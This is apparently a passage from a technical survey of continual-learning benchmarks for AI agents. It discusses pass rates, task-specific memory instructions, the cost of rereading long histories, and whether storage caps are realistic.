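*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer chains of work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. If an agent fails the first assignment, the four it never attempted also count as failures, so the pass rate reflects general ability as much as learning. Feedback after a failure and a second try raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 points, but this gain comes from correcting the same assignment and doesn't show that the agent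 applies the lesson to the next one.

Other recent benchmarks cover more kinds of work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software problems by repository, and FutureSim, in which agents forecast events as news arrives in chronological order. The paper's own tasks are machine learning experiments, each with a fixed budget.

The next table sets three of the benchmarks against the constraints.

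| | TRACE | LifelongAgentBench | Continual Learning Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task stated to the model | yes, by a fixed prompt | yes, as a goal in words | yes, but not every change in the hidden regularity |
| Length | 8 tasks | 1,396 tasks in 3 environments | about 300 problems in 6 domains |
| Cap on storage | none in the rules | varied, 0 to 64 records in the prompt | none |
| Cap on computation | none across methods | none, tokens reported for some runs | steps per problem, cost reported |
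| Old tasks tested again | yes | no | in part, when old conditions return |
| Comparison without learning | examples in the prompt | no records | same system without history |

### When the agent knows which lesson applies

The task label matters for agents too, even though the task is usually clear from the request. An agent asked to fix a program still has to work out which earlier lesson about programs is relevant.

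*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du et al., 2026) isolates this effect much as Farquhar and Gal's masked test did for classifiers. An agent repairs programs in 12 rounds drawn from nine families of bug. After a round it may write a 360-character instruction, which it keeps if the instruction passes a set of tests. In one version, the agent uses its latest instruction for every program. In the other, the benchmark supplies the bug's family, and the agent uses only the instruction it learned from that family.

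In the controlled comparison, Cheng and colleagues reused the same instructions and repaired programs, and changed only which instruction each program received. The average score was 0.713 when every program received the same instruction and 0.816 when the family label determined the instruction. An agent that never learned scored 0.775, so learning lowered the score unless the label was used.

Bugs in a real code repository aren't sorted into families beforehand. Choosing the instruction by the words it shares with the task scored 0.026 lower than choosing it by the family label, with the same amount of storage. A test that supplies the label therefore overstates how well such a memory would perform in use, but by much less than the 0.103 difference between the two versions.

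### Does a long context make the constraints obsolete?

Limits on storage and replay may seem pointless for a model that can read everything it has ever done. *Continual Learning Bench* gives this view some support, because a full history was the best or joint best choice for both models in the table.

The cost of rereading, however, grows with the square of the sequence length. If each task adds 5,000 tokens and the model reads the whole history once per task, it reads 4.1 million tokens over 40 tasks and 401 million over 400, almost a hundred times as many for ten times as many tasks. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Asawa and colleagues used this discount where they could, but the total cost still grows in the same way.

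The history also outgrows a million-token context window after 200 tasks, at 5,000 tokens per task. The system then has to drop, summarise or search its records, as a method with a fixed buffer does. Asawa and colleagues note that their sequences are shorter than the longest ones practitioners might care about.

More text in the prompt doesn't always help, even when it fits. In the experiment on grouping, adding one past success raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the knowledge graph from 0.27 to 0.32. Adding sixteen gave the same 0.32 with six times as many tokens. In the main experiment, 16 records overflowed graphics cards with 80 GB of memory. The models tested are small ones from 2024, and newer models make better use of long prompts.

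Newer models still struggle when old records become false. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also measured the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, where only older lessons can help, and found almost none for GPT-5.4 with its full history. It learned within each stretch of similar problems but carried little over to the next. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that existing agents with memories forget as their experience accumulates.

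Unlimited storage thus prevents forgetting caused by the loss of old data, but a system must still find the right record and rely on it. The constraints on task labels, sequence length and similarity between tasks all affect how difficult this is.

### Unlimited storage as the realistic case

A cap on stored text would be artificial for many companies. LifeMem's experiments cover more than 13,000 tasks. If each task left a 10,000-token record, the records would take up about 520 MB and cost about one cent a month to store at the price Prabhu and colleagues used. A company that already keeps such logs has no reason to limit an agent to a few hundred of them.

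A test for this case can leave storage unlimited and cap the text the model reads and writes per task, since that is what the company pays for. The cap has to include the calls that write and revise notes, because ACE cost so much even though it didn't read a longer history than its rivals. The test should also include changes like the database migration, because retrieval looks easier than it is when the archive is never wrong.

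The test also needs an upper bound. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that an agent revises batch by batch with notes written in one go from all the records. Writing the notes in one go serves as the equivalent of joint training, and any shortfall against it comes from learning in sequence. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticises offline tests of memory for treating it as a static add-on and missing what happens as the system reorganises and loses information.

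A cap on storage still makes sense for a phone or a robot, where the model and a long prompt share limited working memory. In a hospital that has to delete records, staff can erase a patient's transcript from a text archive far more easily than they can remove its influence from trained weights. But if the agent has written a general lesson from that patient's case in its notes, the lesson remains after the transcript is erased, so the system also has to record which transcripts each note came from.
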